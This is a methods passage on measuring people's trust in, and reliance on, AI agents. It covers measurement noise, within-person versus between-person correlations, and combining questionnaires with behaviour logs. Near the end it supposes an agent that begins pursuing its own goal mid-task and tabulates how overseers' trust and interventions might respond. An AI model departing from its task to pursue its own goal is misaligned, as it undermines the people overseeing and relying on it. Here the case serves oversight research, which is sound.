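Measurement error makes the observed correlation between trust and reliance weaker than the true one, an effect psychologists call attenuation. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6, a good questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, and the behavioural measure has a reliability of 0.4 because it is based on only a few decisions. The observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, so it would be 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.36.

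Behaviour is often the noisier measure, because a single decision depends on mood, attention and the details of the case. Collecting more decisions helps:

reliability of k decisions = k × reliability of one decision / (1 + (k − 1) × reliability of one decision)

If one decision has a reliability of 0.1, six together have a reliability of 0.4 and 36 together have a reliability of 0.8. In the example, going from six decisions to 36 would raise the observed correlation from 0.36 to 0.51, even if the people and their trust stayed the same.

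Noise cannot fully explain the weak correlation between self-report and behaviour, though. With the same reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, Patton's average of 0.15 would imply a true correlation of 0.25, which is still low. For the true correlation to be 0.6, the behavioural measures would need a reliability of about 0.07, and measures that unreliable would be useless for most purposes.

Noise also shrinks effect sizes, because it increases the spread of scores within each group. With these reliabilities, an effect equally large in trust and dependence would look 1.5 times as large in trust as in dependence. That could account for part of the twofold difference that Patton and Wickens found when the automation improved.

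A correlation can also be low because people barely differ in their behaviour. If nearly everyone follows an adviser on nearly every decision, there is little variation for trust to explain, however precisely researchers measure trust.

### Differences between people and changes within a person

Patton's average describes differences between people. Whether a person relies on an agent more when their own trust rises is a separate question, and it can have a different answer. In this invented example, three people rate their trust in an agent from 0 to 10 in each of three weeks, and a log records the share of tasks they delegate:

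| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah: trust | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Farah: tasks delegated | 50% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Tom: trust | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Tom: tasks delegated | 20% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Yuki: trust | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Yuki: tasks delegated | 50% | 60% | 70% | 60% |

Each person delegates ten percentage points more whenever their trust rises by one point, so the correlation within each person is 1, but the correlation between the three people's average trust and average delegation is zero. Farah trusts the agent least but delegates as much as Yuki, perhaps because Farah has twice as much work. Tom delegates little because he is quick at the job himself.

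Treating the nine pairs of numbers as if they came from nine people would give a correlation of 0.22, which measures neither the differences between the three people nor the changes within each person.

Which correlation matters depends on the purpose. A company that wants to use a questionnaire to identify employees likely to over-rely on an agent needs a strong correlation across people, which the evidence suggests it will not find. A designer who wants to know whether a visible mistake will make users more careful needs the correlation within a person, which is almost impossible to infer from the low average across people.

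Measuring the same people repeatedly is necessary but not enough, because trust and reliance may both change over time for other reasons. Farah, for example, might grow used to the agent and also get busier every week. To address this, researchers can change the agent's behaviour at a randomly chosen point and check whether trust and reliance both change soon afterwards.

### Choosing between the measures

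The case for measuring behaviour is that it affects task performance. In the Army study, 10% more time with the automation on was associated with about one extra point in the task score, and the pilots' use of the automation, rather than their opinion of it, helped them with the task. Software can also record use continuously without interrupting anyone. Ranes and colleagues cite an earlier review, led by Ranes, that rated behavioural measures the most suitable for aviation medicine.

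These are good reasons to measure reliance, but reliance still doesn't measure trust. If the Army researchers had treated compliance as trust, they would have concluded that pilots trusted the automation most when they were overworked. Behavioural measures can also contradict each other. Experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent more often but also let it act without approval more often, and a researcher would have to decide which of these showed trust. Trust also matters for predicting whether people will keep using an agent. An employee who uses one only because of a deadline will probably stop after it passes, while one who trusts the agent may carry on.

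Trust is an attitude, so the most direct way to measure it is to ask people about it. Lee and See maintain that researchers can measure trust consistently and that it affects reliance, with people tending to use automation they trust and reject automation they don't. Trust can matter even when behaviour stays the same. Patton points out that operators who must depend on a system they distrust may feel more stress and spend more time watching it, which harms their other work. These effects would not show up in a log of how long the system was switched on.

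But people can answer a direct question inaccurately. The result may depend on the questionnaire, as the difference between the Jian and Chancey scales suggests. People also cannot report an influence they have not noticed, such as the agent's assigned preferences in the farming trial.

Collecting both self-reports and behavioural data helps because they tend to be inaccurate for different reasons. A heavy workload can make people comply more without trusting the system more, while a human face can raise trust ratings without leading people to follow more advice. If reported trust and reliance both change when an agent's behaviour changes, neither workload nor a human face is likely to explain the whole result.

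A sceptic could reply that two measures give researchers two chances to find what they want, and that when the measures disagree, nothing shows which to believe. This is a fair objection to a study that interprets the disagreement only after seeing it. Researchers can largely meet it by stating beforehand what each pattern would mean. For an agent that starts to pursue its own goal halfway through a task, they might write:

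| | Interventions rise | Interventions do not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Trust falls | People noticed a problem and acted on it | People noticed a problem but found it too costly or difficult to act |
| Trust does not fall | People corrected individual actions without changing their view of the agent | People did not notice the change, or did not mind it |

Researchers would still need to test these hypotheses, for example by making it easier to intervene and checking whether people in the top right cell then do so.

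Frequent questions about trust may also make participants more suspicious, which would change the behaviour researchers want to observe. To check, researchers could ask a random half of the participants for ratings throughout the task and the other half only at the end. If the first group intervenes more, the questions have affected their behaviour.
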